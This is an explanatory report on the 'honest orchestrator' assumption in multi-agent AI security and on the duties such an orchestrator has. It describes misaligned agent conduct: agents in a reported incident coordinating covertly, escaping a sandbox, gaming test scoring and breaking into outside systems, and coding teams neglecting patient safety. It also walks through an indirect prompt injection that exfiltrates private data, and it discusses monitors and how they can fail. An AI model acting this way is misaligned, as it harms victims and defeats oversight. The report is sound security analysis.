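# The honest orchestrator assumption in hierarchical multi-agent AI systems

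## How an AI system with a central coordinating agent works

In a hierarchical multi-agent AI system, one central agent splits a user's task into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. The central agent is called the orchestrator or, in some papers, the manager, supervisor, planner or coordinator. The agents under it are called workers or subagents. Security studies of these systems usually assume that an attacker can control workers, documents or outside services, but that the orchestrator is honest. This honest orchestrator assumption matters because the orchestrator makes most of the decisions during a task.

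### Agents and tools

Such a system is built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, an LLM answers a prompt and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent is an LLM inside a program that gives it a memory and lets it act through tools. A tool can be a database, a web search, an outside service, or any other function that the program will run when the LLM calls it.

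*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons about both, plans one or more actions towards its goal, picks one and carries it out with a tool. It then stores the result in memory and starts the loop again. At any given moment, the model works from its context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier steps and the output of the tools.

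### A personnel assistant

The running example is a personnel assistant for a company, a small orchestrated system that Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built for *OMNI-LEAK*. Staff talk to an orchestrator whose only two tools are other agents. The database agent turns a plain-English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, runs it and answers in plain English. The email agent writes and sends messages.

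The database has two tables about the company's employees. Any user of the assistant may use the public table. The private table holds social security numbers, and the database agent can open it only when the user has the right privileges. Otherwise, the agent cannot detect that the table exists.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a personnel manager asks the assistant to find out which department Mark works in and email the answer to the payroll office. The request appears in the orchestrator's context after its system prompt, which contains instructions to plan, delegate and integrate the results. So the orchestrator first splits the request into two subtasks, a lookup and an email, and the email has to wait for the lookup.

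Next, the coordinating agent chooses a worker for each subtask, based on little more than a short description of what each worker does. The choice is trivial with two workers, but the same method is also used at larger scale. In Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, the main agent compares a task with the description that each subagent's developer wrote, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

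Then the orchestrator writes the instructions. The database agent has not seen the conversation, so the orchestrator has to send it a message that makes sense without that context, such as "Which department does Mark work in?" In Claude Code, a subagent likewise normally starts with a fresh context, a task message written by the main agent, and background such as the project's standing instructions. The exception is a fork, a special kind of subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A user can select a particular subagent by typing its name after an @ sign, but the main agent still writes its prompt. Workers therefore learn what the user wants mostly from what the orchestrator chooses to tell them.

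Worker agents receive data and permissions along with their instructions, but the arrangements differ between systems. In the personnel assistant, permissions depend on the user. Because the personnel manager has the necessary privileges, the database agent can reach the private table during this task, although a question about Mark's department needs only the public one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes subagents that share the main agent's files and inherit its outside tools and the credentials for them. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, all agents in the company's Managed Agents service share files and credentials, but a developer can give each predefined worker its own short list of tools. A worker that the orchestrator creates during a task gets the orchestrator's tools.

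The database agent runs its query and replies that Mark works in Engineering. The orchestrator puts that answer and the payroll address into a message to the email agent, which sends the email and confirms that it was sent. The orchestrator then decides whether the job is finished. Its system prompt includes an instruction to ask a worker again if a reply is unclear. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing erratic behaviour in agent systems, gives the central orchestrator the same supervisory role of monitoring progress and deciding whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

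Finally, the orchestrator reports to the user. The personnel assistant's system prompt asks for a polished final answer and prohibits raw output from the workers. Commercial systems have a similar default. OpenAI directs developers to the main agent's response for the combined result and warns that the live stream of events is not a full transcript of the messages between agents. Each subagent's history is saved and can be read, but a user who doesn't read it has only the orchestrator's account.

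The three agents in the personnel assistant therefore have very different views of the same task.

| Agent | What reaches it | What it can do | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request, a description of each worker, every worker's reply | Call either worker, answer the user | Database rows, except as the database agent reports them |
| Database agent | A question in plain language, and the tables that the user's privileges open | List tables, read their structure, check and run queries | The user's original request, the email agent |
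| Email agent | An address and some information to send | Write and send an email | The user's original request, the database agent, the origin of the information |

Only the orchestrator has information about both workers and how their jobs fit together. Naik and colleagues consider this partly a safeguard, since controlling one worker gives an attacker too little information to do much damage through it alone. But they note that it also creates "a single point of control that must remain reliable". Much of the orchestrator's information is second-hand, since it reads what the database agent wrote about the table but never the table itself.

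### The loop in symbols

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, give the same process a compact notation. They write the user's task as $t$ and the orchestrator, which they call the manager, as $\hat{a}$. The workers are in $n$ groups, $A_1$ to $A_n$. All the agents in a group have the same role, and $a_j^k$ is the $k$-th agent in group $j$. A system for legal work might have one group of case-analysis agents, some running on different LLMs. The work proceeds in rounds $i = 1, 2, \dots$, each with three steps.

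1. The manager looks at $t$ and at the subtasks already finished, and derives the next subtask, $t_i$. It hands $t_i$ to the group with the right role. That group is $B_i$, which is simply whichever of the $A_j$ the manager picked.
2. Each agent in $B_i$ works on $t_i$ independently and returns a response. The response of the $k$-th agent is $r_i^k$, and $R_i$ is the set of all the responses in that round.
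3. The manager turns the responses into one answer with an aggregation rule, $\mathcal{A}$. The result is $y_i = \mathcal{A}(R_i)$.

After each round the manager decides whether the task needs another subtask. If it stops after $h$ rounds, it holds a list of subtasks with their answers, $G_h = \{(t_1, y_1), \dots, (t_h, y_h)\}$, and from these and the original task it writes the final answer:

$$y = \hat{a}(t, G_h).$$

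The aggregation rule might, for example, have the manager's LLM summarise all the responses, or it might score each response and keep the best. SecMAS, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, is an aggregation rule. It matters most when groups are large. In their test systems, one manager directs four groups of ten agents.

In the personnel assistant, each group has one agent, so $R_1$ contains a single response and $\mathcal{A}$ has nothing to reconcile. The first subtask $t_1$ is the question about Mark, and $y_1$ is "Engineering". The second subtask $t_2$ is the email, and $y_2$ is the confirmation that it was sent. Here $h$ is 2, and $y$ is the final message that the personnel manager reads.

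The user supplies $t$. The developer sets up the groups and, typically, the rule $\mathcal{A}$. The workers supply only the responses in $R_i$. The manager does everything else: it produces each $t_i$, chooses each $B_i$, applies the rule, decides when to stop and produces the final $y$. Adding workers to a group can dilute one bad response within a round, but it does not make the manager's outputs more reliable, because there is only one manager, $\hat{a}$.

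### Stars and free networks

The personnel assistant is a star network, in which the orchestrator is linked to every worker and the workers are not linked to one another. Any information one worker gets from another therefore passes through the orchestrator. A star with ten workers has ten links, whereas eleven agents that all talk to one another have 55.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four common ways to organise multiple agents: layered, centralised, decentralised, and a shared message pool, in which agents exchange information through a common store. The centralised form is among the most widely used in practice, according to *InconLens*.

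A star and a free network differ in who steers the work as well as in the number of links. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) separates communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the steering of the work. In a centralised system, the orchestrator steers by splitting the task and watching progress, while messages carry findings to and from the workers. In a decentralised system, agents debate in rounds, using the same messages to share information and to decide where the work goes next, so no single agent controls the plan. A peer that distrusts a claim can challenge it in front of the others, which a worker in a star cannot do. The paper also describes a hybrid, a star with some direct links between workers.

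Actual products are more complicated than these diagrams. In Claude Code, a subagent can start its own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation, so several agents in the tree can act as small orchestrators. According to Anthropic, subagents with a messaging tool can also write directly to other named agents, and a separate feature, agent teams, lets sessions communicate with each other. The company's Managed Agents service allows only one level of delegation.

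### Why developers use an orchestrator

Both companies sell orchestration as a ready-made service. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced the feature's public beta for developers in May. A lead agent breaks up a job and gives each piece to a specialist with its own model, prompt and tools. Netflix uses the feature to search the logs of hundreds of software builds in parallel for recurring problems. The lead agent need not run on the most capable model in the system. Another customer, a writing service called Spiral, runs its lead agent on Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, and leaves the drafting to subagents on the larger Opus.

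OpenAI's equivalent followed in September. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) gives the example of a web service that has begun to return too many errors. The main agent sends subagents to examine recent deployments, the errors and the service's dependencies, then combines their findings.

One reason to divide work among subagents is speed. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session with four subagents, three of which took roughly twelve, seven and five and a half minutes. Running in parallel, they finished in about twelve minutes instead of the twenty-five or so they would have needed one after another. Specialisation is another reason, because a worker with a narrow prompt and a few well-chosen tools is easier to direct and restrict than one agent with every capability.

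The third reason is context length. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its programming agent Codex, warns of "context pollution", where noisy intermediate output buries useful information, and "context rot", where performance declines as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. Workers keep test logs and failed attempts in their own contexts and return a summary. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a similar account but advises developers to use multi-agent designs only when the benefit justifies the extra cost.

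Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks the third reason is the one that matters in long sessions. In the session with four subagents, the orchestrator proposed a routine check on its workers, and the tool it used pulled a worker's entire raw transcript into the main context. The transcript took up tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), which stayed there for every later step. Garg presents this as one engineer's experience, without proper measurements, but it still usefully describes the division of labour. Workers are disposable, and only the orchestrator builds up an understanding of the job. Isolating the workers keeps everyone's context short, but it also leaves them unable to tell whether the parts together do what the user asked for.

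### Indirect prompt injection and threat models

An LLM receives its instructions and its data as one run of text, and it can mistake data for instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, document or database field, and an agent later reads and follows them while working for somebody else. For example, the public table in the personnel assistant has a free-text field for department names. Anyone who can edit that field can enter text that reads like an instruction, and Naik and colleagues used it in an attack that ends with private data being sent out by email.

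Whether a system counts as secure against such attacks depends on the threat model, the set of assumptions about who may attack, what they control and which parts are safe. A guarantee proved under one threat model may not hold under another. Wang and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The attacker wants the system to give a wrong final answer, either any wrong answer or a particular one. The attacker controls one or more workers, perhaps because an untrustworthy outside firm supplied them or because the attacker broke into the computers that run them. These workers can send the manager anything and can agree on their responses beforehand. Depending on the version, the attacker may also know the honest workers' responses, the rule $\mathcal{A}$ and the LLM behind the manager. Even in the strongest version, where the attacker knows all three, the manager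 still applies the rule and writes $y$ as its developer intended.

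## What it means for an orchestrator to be honest

Papers often state the honest orchestrator assumption briefly, or leave the orchestrator off the list of possible attackers. An orchestrator has several jobs and can fail at any one of them while doing the others properly, so a precise statement of the assumption has to cover them all.

### The six duties

From here on, an honest orchestrator is one that performs six duties. This report compiled the list to make an often unstated assumption exact, and it is not standard in the literature. The table applies each duty to the personnel assistant and the earlier request to find Mark's department and email it to payroll. The assistant has only one email agent, so the example for the choice of workers supposes that the company has added another, run by an outside firm that charges for each message.

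| Duty | What it requires | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful planning | Subtasks that cover the whole request, including its conditions, and add nothing else | A lookup, then an email to payroll | An extra subtask that sends a copy to an outside address |
| Fair choice of workers | The worker that best serves the user | The company's own email agent | The outside firm's agent, at extra cost and with no benefit to the user |
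| Truthful instruction | True statements to workers about the task and who authorised it | "Which department does Mark work in?" | Telling the email agent that the user approved an attachment the user has never seen |
| Limited delegation of authority | Only the data and permissions that each subtask needs | The email agent gets a department name and an address | The email agent gets Mark's whole record, with his social security number |
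| Faithful combination of results | An answer that reflects what the workers returned, including gaps and conflicts | The database agent finds two Marks, and the orchestrator asks the user which one | The orchestrator picks one Mark and never mentions the other |
| Truthful reporting and logging | An answer and records that match what happened | "The email agent confirmed the message to payroll" | The same sentence after the email failed, or a log with one email missing |

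One act can break several duties. If the orchestrator responds to the question about Mark by having the email agent send everyone's social security number to a stranger, it has added a subtask nobody asked for and shared data that agent did not need. If it then leaves the email out of its answer, it has also reported falsely.

The orchestrator is judged against the information it was given. Suppose the database wrongly lists Mark under Sales, and the orchestrator passes on "Sales". The user gets a wrong answer, but the orchestrator has still fulfilled all six duties.

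They also concern conduct rather than motives, which matches how formal security work uses the word "honest". *MAGIQ* (2026), a governance system for agents with security proofs, defines security by comparison with an "ideal functionality", an imaginary party that does everything correctly. If the orchestrator is honest, this party executes the user's task as specified. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers decentralized systems, where each agent may pass a task on to the next. Its honest agents send their messages before a deadline and give an auditor their records on request. Its malicious agents may depart from the protocol in any way (Byzantine behaviour), although the paper assumes they do not collude.

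A protocol specifies which messages each party should send, so deviations are easy to define. An LLM orchestrator, however, makes a new plan for each request, and two quite different plans can both be faithful. The six duties therefore leave room for judgement, especially in planning and choosing workers, and a plain-language definition is unlikely to remove it.

### Competent, curious and trusted

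An honest orchestrator can be bad at its job. It may choose a poor plan or trust what it reads too readily. The orchestrator in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), for example, accepted a worker's false all-clear without checking the file. Naik and colleagues measured competence and security separately, competence by how often the personnel assistant answered ordinary questions correctly and security by the average number of queries an attacker needed for one successful theft. They also excluded two smaller models that could not handle simple requests or carry out the attack.

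Honesty and competence partly overlap, because honest conduct requires a minimum of competence. An orchestrator that reads "Engineering" and writes "Sales" has failed to combine results faithfully, even if by mistake, and the payroll office cannot tell the mistake from a lie.

Cryptographers call a party "honest but curious" if it follows the procedure exactly but learns whatever it can along the way. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email Mark's social security number to payroll, and is entitled to do so. The orchestrator carries out the request correctly, but the number has passed through its context, and anyone who runs the model or stores its logs may be able to read it. None of the six duties rules this out. To hide the number from the orchestrator, a company needs a system in which the number never enters the orchestrator's context.

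"Trusted" is the most misleading of these words. In security, a trusted component is one that the guarantee relies on, whether or not the component is trustworthy. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) studies orchestrators that find outside agents through "agent cards", which are descriptions published by the agents' providers. The paper assumes that the orchestrator and its execution environment are trusted. This trust covers the orchestrator's software and the environment it runs in, but not its decisions, because the paper also assumes that an attacker can write a card whose text enters the orchestrator's context and may change which agent it selects.

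*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) makes the same division explicitly. In its threat model, the attacker cannot touch other agents' credentials or configuration, but how those agents interpret what they read is "not assumed safe". This wording is better than just "trusted" because it shows which half of the orchestrator the guarantee relies on.

### Misled, compromised and misaligned

Suppose the personnel assistant has just emailed the private table to an outsider. The orchestrator may have been misled, meaning it was trying to serve the user but acted on false or planted input, such as a database note with a made-up rule that every request requires an audit email. It may have been compromised, meaning an attacker was directing its behaviour, perhaps after breaking into the server and rewriting the system prompt. Or it may have been misaligned, meaning it pursued an aim of its own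 that conflicted with the user's, with no attacker involved.

An orchestrator can be both misled and compromised, because "misled" describes how it came to act as it did and "compromised" describes who was directing it. False data about Mark's department misleads the orchestrator without giving anyone control over it. A planted instruction also gives the attacker control, for as long as the orchestrator obeys it. Naik and colleagues accordingly describe their attack as compromising the orchestrator.

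The right defense depends on why the orchestrator is dishonest. Filtering its input may protect it from being misled but will not stop an attacker who can edit its system prompt. A misaligned orchestrator could misbehave even if no one has tampered with it, its workers or the documents they read.

### Honest aims with dishonest effects

An orchestrator that sincerely obeys a planted instruction is the difficult case for any definition of honesty. It mistakes a planted audit note for a company rule, has a private table sent out, and reports the task as finished. Its developer's code is intact, and it has no plans of its own. One can reasonably argue that it is still honest, since people do not usually call the victim of a fraud a fraudster.

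The argument fails when "honest" appears in a security guarantee. A typical guarantee for the personnel assistant would be that if the attacker controls only the public table and the orchestrator is honest, no private data leaves the company. If "honest" refers to aims, the attack by Naik and colleagues is a counterexample. The attacker controlled one text field in the public table, and the social security numbers left the company even though the orchestrator aimed only to help. If "honest" refers to conduct, the orchestrator stopped being honest during the attack, so the guarantee remains true but no longer applies.

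A security guarantee needs to define honesty by the orchestrator's conduct rather than its aims, because the harm depends on which messages it sends, not why it sends them. Conduct is also easier to check. An auditor can compare a plan with a request and an instruction with a log, but there is no agreed method for establishing an LLM's aims, or even for deciding what they would consist of.

This choice makes the assumption much stronger than it looks, because the orchestrator has to perform its duties on every input that the threat model lets an attacker produce. An author who lets workers send any message and assumes an honest orchestrator has assumed that no worker's message can stop the orchestrator from performing its duties. That includes resistance to indirect prompt injection, which is often the property in doubt.

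Honesty also describes an orchestrator's behaviour over a period, not a permanent trait. An orchestrator can be honest for nine steps and become dishonest at the tenth because of a reply it reads.

### A team with no attacker

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents acts as safely as a single agent running on the same model. Nobody attacked the team and no agent had a hostile role, so the study is a useful test of which safety problems can remain when the orchestrator is honest.

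In the software experiments, the team had one project manager and eight coders in a star network. The project manager split the task into eight modules and gave one to each coder. All nine agents also shared a workspace. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

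The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which alone brought the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and the researchers recorded the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone, or on another task, therefore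 poorly predicted how a team of its copies would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. They had an LLM read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. In ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs. Agents that did notice sometimes said the fix was another agent's job or argued that it was unnecessary.

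The researchers then tried to close the gap. In one version, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work and shared it with every coder. In another, it named one coder as safety lead, who could change any file. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, across all five models. The middle column gives the share of the sepsis gain that testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for.

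| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | Share accounted for | Recommender gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The specification by itself helped modestly, and very little of that help came from agents testing or repairing the program. The researchers infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules. Combining the specification with a safety lead was the most reliable arrangement. Concentrating responsibility in the orchestrator did not close the sepsis gap, whether coders had to refer every safety concern to the project manager or the project manager reviewed each piece of work. This may be partly because the project manager could read files but had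 no tools for editing them.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. On the recommender task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference between single agents and teams, and that figure was not statistically significant. The researchers also note that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the percentages do not establish causes. All five models came from Anthropic.

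It is unclear whether the project manager broke one of the six duties, because the study scored the programs and transcripts, not the plans. A plan can cover all eight modules without assigning anyone to run the finished program on patient records. Faithful planning therefore has to make someone responsible for the conditions that apply to the whole task. But the specification had only a modest effect, which suggests that an orchestrator can meet this standard and still end up with an unsafe result. The outcome in these experiments also depended on whether some agent had the authority to repair the others' work.

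### Certifying steps and certifying results

The project manager in that study was at least given the safety goal. Many orchestrators have a narrower job, according to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), which argues that the programs that coordinate coding agents fulfil "coordination contracts" and not "verification contracts". In its schematic example, a job counts as complete when the worker's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the declaration has held for at least two confirmations. A later component looks for the text "tests: pass" in the worker's report, but neither step involves running a test.

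Their wider concern is what happens when people approve the output. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision $D$ as follows:

$$\text{Vacuum}(D) \iff \text{Occurred}(D) \land \forall E : \neg\big(\text{Authority}(E, D) \land \text{Capacity}(E, D)\big)$$

In words, the decision took effect, but no person or system $E$ had both the formal right to make it and the time, attention and access needed to understand it. Agents produce decisions at a rate $G$, and human reviewers can properly check them at a rate $H$. A company can raise $G$ by running more agents, while $H$ grows only with its staff. Once $G$ is far enough above $H$, reviewers approve changes because the automated checks passed. Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding checks makes this worse, since reading a passing result takes less time than reading the code.

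This is a conceptual argument with invented examples and no measurements. It assumes that a person approves each decision separately. It does not estimate when review becomes a formality. The distinction between steps and results does not depend on any of that.

The distinction limits what an honest orchestrator may claim under its duty of truthful reporting. It can log that a worker reported passing tests, but if it logs that the tests passed when it hasn't seen them run, it claims more than it knows. In the personnel assistant, the orchestrator knows that the email agent confirmed a message, but not that payroll received it. An honest orchestrator vouches for the process, but a guarantee about the result requires checking the result.

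### Agents that went around the centre

So far, the workers have depended on the orchestrator for their view of the task. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way to work together without one. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for each other in an internal service for distributing software packages. They escaped the network restrictions on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

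Early coverage left it unclear whether an orchestrator was in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI executives said the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself" in an earlier episode in May, which sounds like a lead agent creating subagents. According to the technical report, however, the agents in the July incident had independent tasks and no orchestrator. OpenAI's models can launch subagents and exchange messages with them through an official collaboration tool, but these agents used the improvised message board instead.

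Coordinators emerged anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the message board and about 1,300 transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. One agent sent around 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

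The six duties do not fit this agent well, because nobody had asked it to coordinate anything and there was no user request to compare its plans with. It does fit the description of a misaligned orchestrator, because it organised attempts to cheat the test's scoring system, against the test's instructions, and no outside attacker was directing it.

Some agents under such coordinators behaved like the sincere orchestrator with the audit note. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

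For systems that do have an orchestrator, the incident exposes the separate assumption that workers can communicate only through it. An orchestrator cannot ensure this by being honest, because it depends on what else the workers can read and write. For example, workers could bypass the orchestrator through shared files, which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products allow. A guarantee that relies on an honest orchestrator to control what workers learn must also rule out such side channels.

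The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. In later tests with ChatGPT's production setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Ordinary workers are therefore probably much less likely to organise themselves like this, but they still could.

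The outside investigators also had to trust orchestrators. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but wrote that they could not rule out lying and might not have noticed it.

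## Why security analyses assume an honest orchestrator

Some papers state the honest orchestrator assumption outright, as *We Have All the Cards* does, while others only seem to make it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) lists the orchestrator among the components it assumes are uncompromised. The paper presents EvidenceNet, a system that checks whether a change to a computer network has worked before declaring it complete. The orchestrator in EvidenceNet is ordinary software that follows a fixed procedure. A separate LLM, the coordinator, does an orchestrator's usual work of turning the operator's request into plans for the other agents. The paper treats the coordinator as untrusted, so it does not assume an honest orchestrator in the usual sense.

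*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption of an honest orchestrator with the assumption of an honest monitor. He and colleagues warn that an orchestrator's faulty planning can spread errors through a system even when every worker does its job properly. They therefore use an LLM to monitor the other agents. It represents each run as a graph, in which agents and tools are nodes and their messages and tool calls are edges, and looks for suspicious nodes, edges and paths. It can then raise an alert, rewrite a message or question the agent concerned. He and colleagues assume that no attacker can compromise the monitor, which is a strong assumption because the monitor is an LLM that reads messages attackers may have influenced.

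Wang and colleagues include only hostile workers in their threat model, which implies that the manager is honest, though they do not state this assumption.

Authors seldom defend the assumption at length, but there are four reasonable arguments for it.

### Every guarantee needs a trusted component

A security guarantee is a claim that a certain harm will not happen, whatever the attacker does with the parts it controls. Something outside the attacker's control has to prevent the harm, or the attacker could switch the protection off. All the work passes through the orchestrator, so it seems the natural part to trust.

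Computer security normally requires some part of the system to be trusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the trusted computing base as whatever the attacker cannot influence. Its example is the no-execute bit, a deterministic hardware setting that stops a processor from running the contents of marked memory as instructions.

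This does not mean the trusted part should be an LLM. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets through 1%, which attackers can exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a $1 - 0.99^{100}$ chance of at least one success, or about 63%. Nobody can prove that an LLM will always enforce a policy, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that look harmless but make it fail. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences built on an LLM may be impossible.

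Size is also a problem, because the trusted part of a system must be "small enough to be validated" and a large neural network is not, according to *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents. *Kairos* treats the host computer, an isolation layer and the monitor as trusted and allows for a fully hostile agent, but it still has to assume that the model's supplier does not collude with the attacker.

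Some papers include a model in the trusted computing base but express doubts about relying on it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt in this base but also calls the LLM an "untrusted code generator". These positions are compatible because an attacker who can rewrite the weights has defeated the system, but intact weights can still produce a bad decision. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has two LLM classifiers in its trusted base and makes reducing this reliance a priority.

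One response is to keep the trusted part but make it small and predictable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a core with no LLM in it, made up of parts such as a parser, a policy engine and an append-only log. Privileged actions have to pass through this core even if an attacker fully controls the planner. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea for known kinds of defect. They introduced four kinds into 24 files of network evidence, for example by presenting a summary as raw output from a device. Two LLM verifiers accepted all 24 files, while a simple rule-based checker rejected them all. The researchers had written the checker's rules for those four kinds of defect, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it would handle others.

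Fixed rules also cover only what a developer can specify in advance. A rule can block emails to outside addresses, but it cannot easily check whether the orchestrator chose the best worker for the user or left a condition out of its plan. Spreading trust across several agents still requires trusting something. *MAS-Shield* (2025) uses agents as auditors and tolerates hostile ones as long as they make up less than a third of the pool, but it assumes that the system picks auditors without bias and that the attacker cannot predict the choice. The argument therefore shows that an analysis must trust something, but not that the orchestrator is a good choice.

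### The deployer runs the orchestrator

A company that deploys an orchestrator usually writes its system prompt and controls its software and updates. The workers may belong to other people, as in Wang and colleagues' threat model. Since a company has little reason to sabotage its own orchestrator, an analysis should focus on the workers.

This argument is fairly convincing for the personnel assistant, because the same company runs the system and relies on it, but much less so when the deployer and the user are different parties. Suppose a travel website runs an orchestrator that books hotels through outside agents, some of which pay the website a commission. The website controls the orchestrator completely and has a motive to break the duty of fair choice, so for the traveller, the deployer is one of the parties that might cheat.

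The deployer can offer records as evidence, but it often controls those too. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the deployer signs a record of each output. The signed record shows the output's origin and integrity, but not that its content is safe. *RAILS* (2026), a protocol for settling transactions between agents, uses the evidence that the party doing the work, and any third parties, "chose to make admissible", rather than the full record of what an agent did.

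Defenders of the assumption could reply that contracts and reputation keep deployers honest, as they do in other industries. That may be a good reason to use the travel website, but it is not a technical guarantee, and a paper that relies on contracts and reputation should name the deployer as a trusted party. Ownership also protects mainly against tampering, not against a misled or misaligned orchestrator.

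### The orchestrator reads less outside material

In a star network, the orchestrator seems safer than the workers below it. Workers open the web pages, emails and files, while the orchestrator mostly reads the user's request and the workers' reports. An attacker who plants text on a web page therefore reaches a worker first, and that worker's narrow view of the system, which Naik and colleagues count as a partial safeguard, limits the damage.

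But a worker that has read a planted instruction can repeat it in its report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* describes an attacker who can manipulate what one subagent reads. Every action in the workspace needs the orchestrator's authority, so the attacker tries to get the orchestrator to adopt the subagent's risky advice. The attacker knows nothing about the system's internals but does know the task and the system's public behavior, so a worker's narrow view is not much of an obstacle. Orchestrators that look for outside agents also read text from strangers directly, in Agent Cards.

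Some designs strengthen the argument by restricting what other agents can return to the orchestrator. *Trident* (2026) divides an agent's work among three LLMs, only one of which reads raw outside data. The planning LLM sends that LLM queries that specify the type of answer, and a deterministic monitor limits how much the answers can influence the planner. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a setting in which the planner fixes the plan before any agent reads untrusted content.

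A fixed plan helps only if the agent has to follow it. In one example from *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, the plan contains a single payment command. An agent that runs the plan unchanged pays at most once, but an LLM agent that obeys an injected instruction pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill.

Restrictions like these also make an orchestrator less flexible. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a website for software projects, finds that the issue depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. This is useful, but it relies on the same ability to take direction from outside text that prompt injection exploits. The argument from lower exposure is therefore good for orchestrators that receive short answers in a fixed format, but weak for those that read free-text reports, such as the one in the personnel assistant.

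### An honest orchestrator makes proofs possible

If an orchestrator may do anything, it can give the user any answer, whatever the workers send. No theorem about the workers could then guarantee anything about that answer. Experiments have a similar problem, because researchers who vary the workers and the orchestrator together may not be able to tell which caused a failure. Assuming an honest orchestrator lets them study one problem at a time.

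The assumption has a good precedent in distributed machine learning, where many computers train one model together. Worker machines calculate gradients, which are estimates of how to adjust the model, and a central machine called the parameter server combines them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server averages the gradients, a single hostile worker can set the average to any value. They proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours, and proved that it withstands $f$ hostile workers out of $n$ if $2f + 2 < n$ and the honest estimates are accurate enough.

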